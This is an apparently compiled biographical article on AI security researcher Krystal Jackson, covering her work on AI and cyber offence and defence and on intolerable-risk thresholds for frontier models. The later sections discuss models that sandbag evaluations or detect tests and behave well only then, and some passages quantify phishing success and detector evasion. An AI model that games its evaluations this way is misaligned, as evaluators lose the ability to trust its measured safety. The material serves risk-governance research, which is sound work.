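# Krystal Jackson: Career and Work on AI, Cybersecurity and Risk Thresholds

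## Education, posts and present role

Krystal Jackson is a researcher on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. She is Director for AI Security at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit think tank, where she leads technical security research on emerging threats from AI, according to her staff biography, *Krystal Jackson*. Most of her published work is about either whether AI will help people who attack computer networks more than those who defend them, or how developers and governments should decide when an AI model is too dangerous to release without further protection. She has written nearly all of it with co-authors.

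These are general-purpose AI models, which developers train on broad data and people can use for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. The most capable are called frontier models. A model that helps a programmer find a mistake in her code can also help an attacker find it and break in, which is roughly how people trained in security policy, like Jackson, came to work on AI.

### Education and first fellowships

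Jackson has a BA in Ethics, History and Public Policy from Carnegie Mellon University and an MS in Information Security Policy and Management from the university's Heinz College. She held a Johnson-Oliver Scholarship at Carnegie Mellon. Her published biographies do not include the year of either degree.

The interests she listed early on reflect both halves of that education. They included the future of weaponised AI, governing advanced technologies to reduce their risks, and value-sensitive design, in which engineers identify whose values a technology affects and design with those values in mind from the start.

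Sources differ on where Jackson held one of her first policy posts. IST lists her as a former Public Interest Technology Fellow at the US Census Bureau. CSET, a later employer whose biography of her was written closer to the time, gives the same title but places it at Carnegie Mellon. This was most likely a single fellowship that the university ran and that she served at the Bureau, though neither IST nor CSET says so or describes her work there. She was also a Youth Organizing Fellow with Americans United, an advocacy group for the separation of church and state, and at some point took part in the research clinic of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit.

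### Georgetown and the federal government

Jackson worked on the CyberAI Project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington that studies how new technologies affect national security. She investigated how advances in AI may alter cyber capabilities and operations, according to *Krystal Jackson*, a biography from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). CSET's founding funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a large programme on AI risk.

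Her title at CSET was Visiting Junior Fellow, and she came through Open Philanthropy's Tech Policy Fellowship, so she was not a CSET staff research analyst, though the bylines could suggest it. Other biographies call her a "Junior AI Fellow" or "Open Philanthropy Junior AI Fellow", and all three titles appear to describe the same post. Her work from this period includes mathematical models of cyber attack and defence (2022) and a report on autonomous cyber defence. CSET also lists an opinion piece on computing power as a driver of AI progress, which she wrote with three co-authors.

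Jackson has also worked for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that protects civilian government networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems and hospitals, protect theirs. IST lists her titles there as Cybersecurity Specialist and AI Capabilities Analyst, but does not make clear whether she held them at the same time. She wrote protocols for evaluating the deployment of AI models in critical infrastructure. This differs from testing a model in a laboratory because the same model can be harmless in a utility's billing office and dangerous in its control room. IST does not name the protocols, so it is difficult to judge how much they influenced CISA's practice.

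### The Frontier Model Forum and Berkeley

Jackson was a Research Associate at the Frontier Model Forum, where her job was to get rival AI laboratories and other interested parties to work together on safety practices and security standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, a non-profit with industry support, in 2023. It publishes advice on managing risk and has allocated more than $10 million to research on AI safety and evaluations. It has also set up a channel through which developers share information about threats from frontier AI, according to the biography of its executive director, Chris Meserole, in *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), a programme from the US standards agency NIST.

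The Forum was founded in 2023, so she cannot have started there earlier. She probably worked at CISA first, because IST names the Forum before CISA each time it lists her past posts, and biographies of this sort usually start with the most recent post. IST gives no dates for either.

She was next affiliated with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at the University of California, Berkeley. Tech Policy Press' *Krystal A. Jackson* lists her as a Nonresident Research Fellow at the centre's AI Security Initiative, which works on the governance and security of AI. An undated biography, Tech Policy Press' *Jessica Newman*, names Newman as the initiative's director. Jackson worked there on risk standards and thresholds for intolerable risk, and a January 2026 paper on measuring cyber risk with Bayesian networks also came out under CLTC's name.

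As a non-resident fellow, she was not based at Berkeley. People often combine such posts with other jobs, so hers may have overlapped with her time at the Forum or CISA, but it is unclear from the biographies whether it did.

Jackson most likely moved from Berkeley to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) in the first half of 2026 or early that summer. Her profile was on IST's website by late July, and on 11 August IST said in *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)* (2026) that she had "recently joined" from Berkeley. An expert survey from June 2026 still lists her at Berkeley, but its organisers may have collected affiliations months before publishing it.

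### Capabilities, risks and thresholds

IST describes her Berkeley research as work on "risk modeling, management, and threshold-setting frameworks", which relates to how developers decide whether a model is safe to release.

Several of them have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. (Meserole also chairs the expert group drafting a US standard for these documents, according to NIST.) These policies usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer promises extra safeguards or restrictions. For example, a company might promise tighter access controls once a model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help.

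The company has to test a model to find out whether it has reached that level. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions for scoring and comparing models. It is easy to repeat, but a high score may partly reflect training on similar tasks. In red teaming, people, often experts, probe a model or system for dangerous behaviour or weaknesses. They can find problems that benchmarks miss, but their results depend a good deal on their skill and how much time they have.

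Neither method directly measures uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user compared with a stated baseline, such as working without AI. Uplift depends on the baseline, so a model that helps a novice a great deal compared with a textbook may add very little compared with a search engine and a free hacking tool.

All of this concerns what a model can do. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, taking in likelihood, severity and context, at which somebody must act. The two kinds of threshold can come apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose that criminals make 200 attempts a year to break into hospitals through a flaw in some common software, that 1% of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs $5 million. The expected loss is

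200 × 0.01 × $5 million = $10 million a year.

A developer then releases a model that can write working attack code for the flaw. The success rate rises to 3%, an uplift of two percentage points, and the expected loss rises to $30 million. If the easier method also attracts new criminals and attempts rise to 600 a year, the expected loss reaches $90 million. The hospitals then install a fix, which cuts the success rate to 0.5% and the expected loss to $15 million, even with 600 attempts.

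The model's ability to write the attack code did not change after its release. A developer watching only a capability threshold would have seen only the arrival of that ability. A regulator with a risk threshold of $50 million would have had reason to intervene when the new attackers appeared, and could have stopped intervening once the hospitals had patched.

Risk thresholds in principle track what people care about, but they are hard to apply. A developer can measure a capability in its own laboratory, whereas the number of attackers, the state of hospital software and the cost of a breach all depend on conditions outside it, and estimates of them are often poor. Capability thresholds are cruder but usable. Much of Jackson's later work deals with this trade-off, and the 2026 Bayesian network paper is an attempt to improve the risk estimates.

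### Work at IST

The Institute for Security and Technology calls itself a "critical action think tank" and brings together policymakers, technologists and companies to work on security problems. Foundations, government bodies, other organisations and individuals fund it. Its chief executive, Philip Reiner, served on President Obama's National Security Council staff and sits on the advisory board of Berkeley's AI Security Initiative, according to RSA Conference's *Phil Reiner*. The institute therefore had a link to Jackson's previous employer besides Jackson herself.

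The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) was working on the security of AI systems before Jackson arrived. In 2025 it incubated the SL5 Task Force. IST's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) presents the project as a response to the "existential problem" of securing the most advanced algorithms and the weights of AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's controls.

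Jackson's own project there is an initiative on recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines this as a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code, becomes meaningfully more capable as a result, and uses the improved version to make further improvements. This feedback separates it from ordinary automation. A model that writes test software for its developers saves them time, but if it finds a better way to train its successor, and the successor finds a better one still, the gains begin to compound.

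The initiative's stated aims are to identify risk thresholds that people can act on, develop ways of monitoring such systems and escalating concerns about them, and write risk management guidance with developers. IST lists only Reiner and Jackson on the team. The initiative started with a grant of $875,000. The announcement does not name the donor outright, but Reiner thanked the Future of Life Institute for its support, and IST names the institute as its partner in the project. The institute is a non-profit best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. This is relevant because one of the initiative's open questions is what signals should lead to a pause in development.

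Jackson's public position at the launch was fairly cautious. She said there was broad agreement on the need for a new kind of oversight but "no consensus on what that should look like", and that the work had to begin before people started to lose meaningful control. Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work on AI and national security, went further and predicted that recursive self-improvement "will compress years of AI development into days". In the same announcement, IST said it expects more gradual progress through many compounding improvements in models, tools and the systems that connect them, and thinks a single breakthrough unlikely.

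Both could be right, if slow compounding eventually becomes fast, but they require different thresholds. If change is gradual, no particular week stands out as the time to act, so someone has to set the threshold in advance. If change takes days, a threshold that only triggers a review will be too slow, and safeguards need to be in place before anyone crosses it.

Jackson had begun to address this in writing by early December 2026. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first post in a series for IST, covers what self-improvement involves, what risks it poses today, how to distinguish it from routine AI development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Distinguishing it from routine development looks like the difficult part. AI systems already automate some of the work of building their successors, so a threshold that counts any such contribution would already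 have been crossed. A threshold that requires a complete loop with no humans in it might be reached too late to serve as a useful warning.

No talk or longer report by Jackson for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had been found by then. Her title is "Director for AI Security" in her biography but "Director for AI Security Research" in the August announcement and on the post. When IST launched two centres in September 2026, one for cybersecurity and one for technology and strategic stability, it kept artificial intelligence as a separate portfolio. Her initiative belongs to that portfolio, and her biography does not assign her to either centre.

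## Work at Georgetown, 2022 to 2023: does AI help attackers or defenders?

At CSET, Jackson wrote mostly with Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow on the CyberAI Project. Their paper *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (August 2022) uses simple mathematical models to examine whether AI favours attackers or defenders, a question usually argued in words. The models cover phishing, the search for software flaws and the race to repair them. Lohn and Jackson changed the inputs to match what AI might do and looked at which side gained. The mathematics is in a technical companion, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022).

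They thought the inputs, and even the form of the equations, were too uncertain to offer the results as forecasts. They mainly hoped that stating their assumptions explicitly would give critics something specific to dispute. Four years later, critics have a fair amount to dispute because there is now evidence on some of the inputs.

### Phishing

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to reveal information or open a harmful link or file. In an example from the policy brief, "Sara" at a food bank asks "Tom", a volunteer, to add his details to a list on her website. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the message for less than half a cent. Attackers used to reserve messages this well tailored ("spear phishing") for a few prominent victims, because somebody had to research and write each one.

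Sending more messages makes it likelier that someone will fall for one, but also that someone will report one. The model assumes that the attacker wants at least one click and no alarm, and that a single report lets the defenders find all the other messages. For N messages,

P(undetected intrusion) = [1 − (1 − click rate)^N] × [(1 − human alert rate)(1 − machine alert rate)]^N.

The click rate is the share of messages on which the recipient acts. The first bracket is the chance that at least one person clicks, which rises with N. The second bracket is the chance that neither a person nor a machine reports any of the messages, which falls with N. The attacker therefore does best with an intermediate number of messages, which Lohn and Jackson calculated for three cases.

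| Scenario | Click rate | Human alert rate | Machine alert rate | Best number of messages | Undetected intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write ordinary phishing | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes as well as a human spear phisher | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| The same, with better automated detection | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

The brief's table lists a human alert rate of 1.5% in the second scenario, which would give 77% at eight messages. The companion uses 0.5%, which does give 84%, so the brief's 1.5% is most likely a mistake.

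If the best campaign has only nine messages, a person can write them, and automation saves the attacker little work. Lohn and Jackson's main conclusion was therefore that they expected no drastic change for organisations that attackers already target often, and more trouble for obscure ones that had never been worth the effort. The prediction of no drastic change is right for an organisation that already receives hand-tailored messages. An organisation that has mostly received ordinary ones would move from the first row to the second, and its chance of an unnoticed break-in would triple.

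*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues with a tool that automatically researched its targets and wrote phishing messages to them. The messages had a click rate of 54%, about the same as those written by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional phishing. Jackson and her co-authors point out that the 2022 paper had reached a click rate of even 30% only under optimistic assumptions about AI. The experiment also suggested that AI could help defenders, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, detected 97.25% of the phishing messages with no false alarms.

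Neither of Jackson's papers puts these figures into the 2022 formula, so these results are a new calculation. With a 54% click rate and the second scenario's alert rates, the attacker's best odds of success rise to about 91%, at five messages. If the machine alert rate then rises to 97.25%, the attacker does best by sending only one message, which succeeds about 1.5% of the time. The odds therefore depend heavily on the detector. To bring them back to 28%, it would have to catch about 47% of messages, nearly twice the rate Lohn and Jackson assumed.

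The 1.5% is probably far too optimistic. The formula treats every message as an independent draw, and human and machine alerts as independent of each other. An attacker who can test drafts on the same detector will send only those that pass, so the 97.25% no longer applies to his messages. The 1.5% also depends on the organisation running such a model on all its incoming mail, where even a tiny false alarm rate would be a nuisance.

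The 91% may be too high as well. People in the experiment clicked on 12% of traditional phishing messages, four times the model's baseline, so the participants or the setting may have been unusually favourable to the attacker. The automated tool's click rate was 4.5 times that of traditional phishing. Applying that ratio to the 3% baseline gives a click rate of 13.5%. The attacker's best odds are then about 71%, at 16 messages, which is still much worse for the defender than 28%.

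Some attackers also don't mind being noticed. By the same formula, a criminal who needs only one click and can work quickly could send 100 ordinary messages, written without AI, and have a 95% chance of getting that click.

### Finding flaws in software

The second model is about vulnerabilities, flaws in software that an attacker can use. Searchers find many at first and then fewer. Earlier studies had fitted this decline with a power law,

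R = C·t^(−α),

where R is the number of new flaws per week, t is the time in weeks, C sets the initial rate and α sets how quickly the finds dry up. Adding up the finds from week 1 to week T gives

total = C/(1 − α) × [T^(1 − α) − 1].

Lohn and Jackson compared a basic fuzzer, a program that feeds software many varied inputs until something crashes, with people who search for flaws and report them to companies for payment. For the fuzzer, they estimated C at 85.5 from a study of fuzzing on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, and set α at 3. For the people, C was about 6 and α about 0.4.

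With these values, the fuzzer finds about 43 flaws in the first year, three-quarters of them in the first week, and the people find about 97. By week 520, the fuzzer's total is still about 43, while the people's has grown to about 416.

The difference depends on whether the exponent α is above or below 1. When α is above 1, T^(1 − α) shrinks towards zero and the total approaches a ceiling of C/(α − 1), here about 43. Running the fuzzer faster only makes the total approach that ceiling sooner. When α is below 1, the same term grows without limit, so the searcher never runs out of flaws to find. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that no real program has infinitely many flaws, but they saw no sign that human searchers were close to finding them all.

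They therefore recommended that funders favor discovery tools that are faster but not more creative. A fast tool with a high α lets a company find and fix nearly all discoverable flaws before release. A creative tool keeps finding flaws for years after customers have installed the software, and each one creates work for defenders and an opportunity for attackers. In the companion's most creative scenario, C stays at the human level and α falls to 0.04, which gives about 270 flaws in the first year and about 2,500 by week 520.

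It is less clear that the flood would do more harm than good, because the equation includes only one searcher. Suppose a company and a criminal both have the creative tool. If they tend to find the same flaws, the company can search first and leave the criminal little to find. But the company's search hardly helps if the pool of flaws is so large that their finds seldom overlap. The advice depends on which case is true, and the power law can't be used to tell them apart.

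Later events have also made the choice that the brief put to funders out of date. Jackson and colleagues begin their 2026 paper with Anthropic's finding that AI had carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group, including the discovery of vulnerabilities. The group used a general-purpose model, so attackers got a creative discovery tool without anyone having to fund one, and defenders can use similar models on their own code. Meta's safety framework, which the 2026 paper also quotes, describes the danger more precisely than the 2022 brief did. One of its thresholds concerns AI that finds and exploits critical flaws "before defenders can find and patch them", and by that standard the speed of repair matters more than the number of flaws.

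### The race to patch

The third model is about repair. Once a flaw is public, defenders have to write a patch that removes it and install that patch everywhere, while attackers have to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to attack. Installing the patch is usually the slow part. In November 2021 a researcher told Apache about Log4Shell, a flaw in one of its very widely used software components. Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw on 9 December, but many systems on the internet were still vulnerable four months later.

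Lohn and Jackson took their figures for delays from earlier studies. For 78% of flaws, developers have a patch before the flaw becomes public, and most of the other patches follow within two months. Installation takes much longer, and only about half of machines are patched after 100 days. Attackers have an exploit for about half of flaws within 50 days.

A system is exploitable when it lacks the patch and an exploit exists, so the model multiplies the two probabilities. For flaws that become public before a patch exists, the exploitable share of systems peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

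Even if developers wrote every patch instantly, the peak share of exposed computers would fall by only about 13%, to roughly 36%. Installing patches five times faster would lower the peak by about 25% and reduce exposure far more later on. The brief gives the reduction in exposed computers on day 100 as "400 percent", but nothing can fall by more than 100%. Recalculating from the companion's parameters gives about 37% of systems exposed on day 100 at today's pace and about 10% with the faster installation. The figure presumably means that exposure is about four times as high without the improvement.

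If exploits appeared instantly, 60% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than in the baseline. If patches appeared instantly too, 30% more would still be exposed. Equal progress in writing exploits and patches therefore favours attackers, because the main delay for defenders is in installing patches. Some machines cannot go offline for an update, and administrators know that a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. Lohn and Jackson recommended work on deployment, including better ways to test patches so that people trust them enough to install them.

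This is the best-supported advice in the paper, and it has held up as AI has made attackers faster. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who, in early 2025, used an AI coding agent to break into networks, write malware and draft ransom notes in a campaign against 17 organisations in one month. In the 2022 model, instant exploits combined with fivefold faster patch installation leave about 15% of systems exposed on day 100, less than half the baseline. But instant exploits also leave every unpatched system exposed on the first day, and faster installation can do little about the first few hours. During those hours, defenders need something other than a patch, such as disconnecting a machine from the network.

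The model also begins when a flaw becomes public, so it omits flaws that attackers find first and keep secret. It treats exploit writing as independent of patching, although the brief notes that attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed. Publishing patches sooner may therefore let attackers start sooner too.

### Autonomous cyber defence

If people are too slow to respond to attacks, software could respond instead. Jackson and Lohn studied this with Anna Knack and Ant Burke in a joint project between CSET and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. For *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) reviewed the research, interviewed 23 experts and experimented with some of the available software. They found that most work on AI in cybersecurity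 was about detecting attacks, and that researchers had largely neglected what to do after detecting one.

The American edition of CSET's *Autonomous Cyber Defense* defines the goal as systems that could strengthen a network, detect threats, and respond to and recover from intrusions "without direct human tasking". Such a system would choose its own actions, some of them high-stakes, but only inside the network it protects. People would build, test and audit it.

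The report focuses on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The method had already produced programs that beat expert humans at Go and the video game Dota 2. By 2023, defence and intelligence laboratories in several countries had built "gyms", simulated networks for training such programs.

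These were still very simple. In one competition, the simulated network had 13 computers and 158 possible defensive actions, of which the winning program considered 36. Its neural networks had about 21,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, compared with 8.2 million for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go. Real networks are far larger, and even ten computers running ten programs each, with ten security settings per program, would allow 1,000 actions. A real attacker may also stay hidden or plant false evidence.

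Size was only one obstacle. A program meant to keep malware off every machine might do so by turning them off. Designers fixed the list of devices and actions before training, so it was unclear how to add a computer to the network afterwards. No one knew whether it was possible to train a good defender without also building a good attacker, which someone could then steal.

The roadmap recommends that governments pay for larger simulations, share data on networks and attacks, run competitions with prizes, and guarantee research teams funding for at least five to ten years. It also recommends that they decide how trustworthy a system must be before it is allowed to take riskier actions without approval, perhaps with graded levels like those for self-driving cars.

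In 2023 the authors knew of no autonomous defence system in operational use and called the idea "a long-term ambition". CSET's *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense* was slightly more optimistic, describing the barriers as "surmountable". The caution looks reasonable for the kind of system they studied. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Newsletter* (2025) covers a UK defence programme to build self-defending military systems. It reported, as the programme entered its final year, that several concepts were ready to support human defenders. Most of the experts interviewed in 2023 had expected this sort of partial autonomy to come first.

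The 2023 report's timeline for autonomy in general was too long. Attackers were running largely autonomous operations by November 2025, using agents built on language models instead of programs trained in gyms. The report did mention that the architecture behind language models might lead to a breakthrough, but gave it only a few lines. These models can read logs, write commands and work on a network they have never seen, which removes much of the difficulty with fixed lists of actions. The report is still current on two questions that remain open even with these models: who may authorise a program to wipe a hospital's computer, and who is liable if the program was wrong. CSET also lists Jackson among the contributors to a 2024 workshop report on AI agents more broadly.

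### Counting computing power

Jackson also wrote an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press with Karson Elmgren, Jacob Feldgoise and Andrew Critch, which CSET published as well. They pointed out that companies share accounting rules for money but had no common way to record how much computing power, or "compute", they used for AI. They called on standards bodies such as NIST, ISO and IEEE to bring together the large companies that already track their compute and agree on a method. They thought this would help with budgets, estimates of carbon emissions and safety. Larger models can have abilities that smaller ones lack entirely, so developers could use a reliable count to decide when to add tests and safeguards.

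Governments have used compute in much this way. An October 2023 US executive order introduced reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act sets extra duties above 10^25, according to Lawfare. These thresholds depend on rules for counting compute, which have been slow to appear. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identified only two open sets of guidelines, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, where Jackson also worked. In *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) object to compute thresholds because a small model in a sensitive setting can also do harm. Jackson and her co-authors had claimed less for compute than these laws imply, calling it "a rough proxy for a model's capabilities" rather than for its risk.

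## Berkeley work on standards and intolerable risk, 2024 to 2025

At Berkeley, Jackson turned from how AI might change cyber attacks to what a developer should do with a dangerous model, and who should decide. She wrote with a small group connected to the AI Security Initiative. The author notes in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) list most of the group's posts as of June 2025. Jessica Newman directed the initiative, and Deepika Raman led its work on thresholds for intolerable risk. Nada Madkour, who has a doctorate in cybersecurity, worked on AI standards. Evan Murphy, a former Google software engineer, was a non-resident fellow, as were Madkour and Jackson. Anthony Barrett is first author of the group's papers on testing and on risk management standards.

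### Cheap tests first

Jackson is second author, after Barrett, of *Benchmark Early and Red Team Often* (2024). It deals with dual-use hazards, the harm people could do with AI abilities that also have legitimate uses. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) summarises its method. A developer starts with open benchmarks, which are quick and cheap but not very accurate. If the score suggests high dual-use potential, experts red-team the model in depth. They work in private so they can use sensitive details that would be dangerous in a public test.

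This saves the experts' time for the models most likely to need it. Missing a dangerous model because it scored low is worse than wasting some of that time on a harmless one that scored high, so it makes sense to send the experts borderline cases. Even that would not catch a model that does badly on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Raman and colleagues cite demonstrations of models doing this.

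### A standard for general-purpose models

The group's longest document, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), is a guide for developers. It adapts a voluntary framework that NIST wrote for AI systems of every kind. Jackson wrote Version 1.1, from January 2025, with seven co-authors. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes this version as the first annual update.

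NIST divides risk management into four functions: "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (identifying risks in context), "measure" (assessing the system) and "manage" (deciding what to do about the risks). Much of this assumes that a developer knows what the system is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't, so the profile's guidance is to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. The profile also assigns each task to whichever organisation has the information or access to do it. For example, the company that trains a model tests the model itself, and a company that builds a medical application on it tests the application.

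The profile's requirement for risk thresholds involves all four functions. Under "map", the developer sets a level of risk it will not accept and considers leaving a margin of safety below it, as engineers do in other fields. Under "measure", red teams test both an early version of the model and the final one, because further training can introduce new weaknesses. The profile quotes Anthropic's advice that experts should spend more than 100 hours probing a model in one domain. Under "manage", the developer checks the threshold before each major decision to continue development or release the model. Under "govern", the developer decides in advance who is responsible for these steps.

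Setting such thresholds is one of nine high-priority steps that the profile treats as a minimum. Another is tracking serious risks that nobody can yet measure. The profile also advises developers who plan to publish a model's weights, which they cannot take back, to offer the model under restricted access first and release the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period.

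The profile describes the process in detail but lets developers set their own thresholds. A company willing to take large risks could follow most of the steps and still set a lax threshold, although Barrett and colleagues say that thresholds should also reflect what society regards as unacceptable. The profile is also voluntary. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press, the Berkeley team called for mandatory standards, including criteria for unacceptable risk, and for regulators with the power to enforce them.

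### Which risks are intolerable?

The 2025 threshold paper proposes some of the limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies had promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The Berkeley group published a first draft that November, which Jackson did not co-write, and consulted people from industry, government, universities and civil society. The draft covered only the malicious use of dangerous capabilities. The final version, which Jackson co-wrote, also covers harms that build up slowly across society.

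It recommends thresholds in eight categories, shortened here. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Risk category | The risk is intolerable if the model... |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | is substantially more useful than sources such as the internet and technical manuals for planning or carrying out an attack |
| Cyber attacks | helps create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defences develop, or exposes new targets |
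| Model autonomy | can copy itself, do open-ended research that helps improve AI models, substantially speed up sensitive research, or help develop offensive autonomous weapons |
| Persuasion and manipulation | beats existing techniques for fraud and identity theft, or spreads misinformation that causes immediate, severe harm |
| Deception | substantially and persistently deceives its evaluators about its abilities or safety |
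| Toxicity | produces illegal toxic content on request, or has strong links to large-scale violence or human rights violations |
| Discrimination | exceeds accepted limits on bias and produces substantially unequal outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace many jobs without adequate mitigation, leaving large groups with no means to subsist |

The stated aim is to prevent these harms rather than react to them, but some of the thresholds don't fit that aim. Before release, a developer can test whether a model helps people plan a chemical attack, but not whether its output will contribute to large-scale violence, which can only be known after the harm has happened. The list's broader scope better reflects what people fear from AI but makes it harder to use when deciding whether to release a model.

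Crossing a threshold doesn't always mean stopping development. For misinformation, the paper recommends keeping a model out of sensitive uses when its estimated risk and the uncertainty about its answers are both high. An error rate that is tolerable in advice about house plants may be intolerable in medicine.

### Margins, baselines and numbers

Because data are scarce, Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. They want developers to act when a model makes a "substantial" difference, before the difference becomes severe. They also think some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, since users can often bypass them with clever prompts or remove them with further training. But they don't want to treat every measurable effect as intolerable, because that would give developers a reason not to look for small effects.

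The choice of baseline matters because comparing each new model only with existing ones can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. In an invented example, novices with a search engine succeed at a dangerous task 10% of the time, and each new model raises that rate by five percentage points. Each increase looks small, but with the fifth model the novices succeed 35% of the time. The paper calls comparison only with existing models a "slippery slope", especially for models with open weights. It accepts this comparison as one measure among several, alongside comparison with the web and with specialist textbooks.

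For CBRN weapons, they propose numerical thresholds for trials in which some participants have a model and others have only the internet. If the trial estimates an attacker's chance of success, or the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points. If it uses some other comparison with experts, the threshold is half the distance from novice to expert, provided that this is at least 10 points. The 25-point rule roughly matches a "yellow line" that Anthropic used as an early warning.

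The 25-point threshold is less cautious than it looks, because a model could raise a terrorist group's chance of success from 1% to 20%, making success twenty times as likely, and still stay below it. For rare catastrophes, a limit on the relative increase would be a useful addition.

The paper is more careful about statistical uncertainty. Suppose a trial finds a rise of 15 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 27. If the average is below the threshold but the top of the interval is above it, the paper recommends a larger trial.

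Their other numerical threshold concerns deception. A model that detects when it is being tested could behave well only then, which would undermine every other test. They suggest measuring how accurately a model distinguishes tests from real use, because researchers cannot yet detect such deception reliably. Guessing would be right half the time. They set the threshold at 60%, unless there is strong evidence that the model's aims match its developer's, and say that a developer should stop scaling up a model that reaches it.

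They present this as a tentative proposal, and it works only with a long test. On 20 questions, a model that guesses at random will score 60% or more about a quarter of the time. On 100 questions, it will do so about 3% of the time. They also point out a worse problem that a longer test can't solve: a model that already recognises tests could answer at random to hide that ability.

### The cyber thresholds

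The paper recommends treating cyber risk as intolerable if an AI model has enough expertise and ingenuity to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks. The risk would also be intolerable if the model's knowledge, use of tools and ease of access changed attackers' methods faster than defences could develop, or if the model made attacks so much more efficient or effective that attackers turned to targets they had previously left alone.

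A developer could test in its own laboratory whether a model can create sophisticated attacks. The other two developments depend on what attackers and defenders do, so they are closer to risk thresholds than to capability thresholds. The concern about new targets also fits Lohn and Jackson's 2022 expectation that AI-written phishing would cause the most trouble for little-known organisations.

None of this is quantified, and the paper's case studies do not include cyber attacks. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* illustrates how a threshold might be more precise: the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

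Raman and colleagues say that a threshold should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict, but their cyber thresholds don't meet that standard. For example, a criminal used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in 2025. One evaluator might say that AI had exposed new targets, and another that criminals had already been extorting such organisations for years. The 2026 paper on Bayesian networks addresses the missing measurements.

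The paper recommends that evaluators give a model the tools and supporting software that a real attacker would add, and test how it works with other models. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single-agent systems on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. A model that looks safe when tested alone may therefore not be safe in a team.

The authors would also set a firm limit earlier for CBRN weapons than for cyber attacks, where they favour a more adaptive approach. They reason that software patches are often cheaper and quicker than physical defences. This is true of writing a patch but less true of installing one, as Lohn and Jackson had found. The contrast with biology still seems right overall, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, whereas a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

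### The argument for saying no

In the June 2025 article, Newman and colleagues used this work to argue for outside control, starting from the companies' own disclosures. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May with stronger protections against misuse and the theft of its weights. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early warning level for cyber attacks, and that a revision within months might reach the "critical capability level". Newman and colleagues concluded that companies were approaching their own thresholds and had to be ready to withhold a model.

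The disclosures support the claim that models were getting close to being intolerably dangerous. They don't show that any had reached that point, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, and Anthropic had judged that its model's worrying behaviour was not a major new risk. They are also slight evidence for the companies' policies, which had at least led to extra safeguards.

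Google had chosen the threshold, and would also judge whether a model had crossed it and decide what to do then. The authors found this "chilling". Countries don't let food and drug manufacturers be the sole judges of their products' safety, and the authors saw less and less reason to make an exception for AI. The comparison works well for conflicts of interest but less well for expertise, because drug regulators have long-established methods for clinical trials, while AI evaluators are still developing theirs.

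Raman and colleagues therefore wanted independent bodies, such as governments, universities, standards organisations and civil society groups, to help set thresholds, test models and monitor how close models are to the thresholds. In a survey they cite, between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

According to the article, cross-industry initiatives are not necessarily independent, because leading AI developers provide nearly all their funding. Jackson has held a post at one industry-supported body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose executive director, Chris Meserole, took part in the consultations for the threshold paper.

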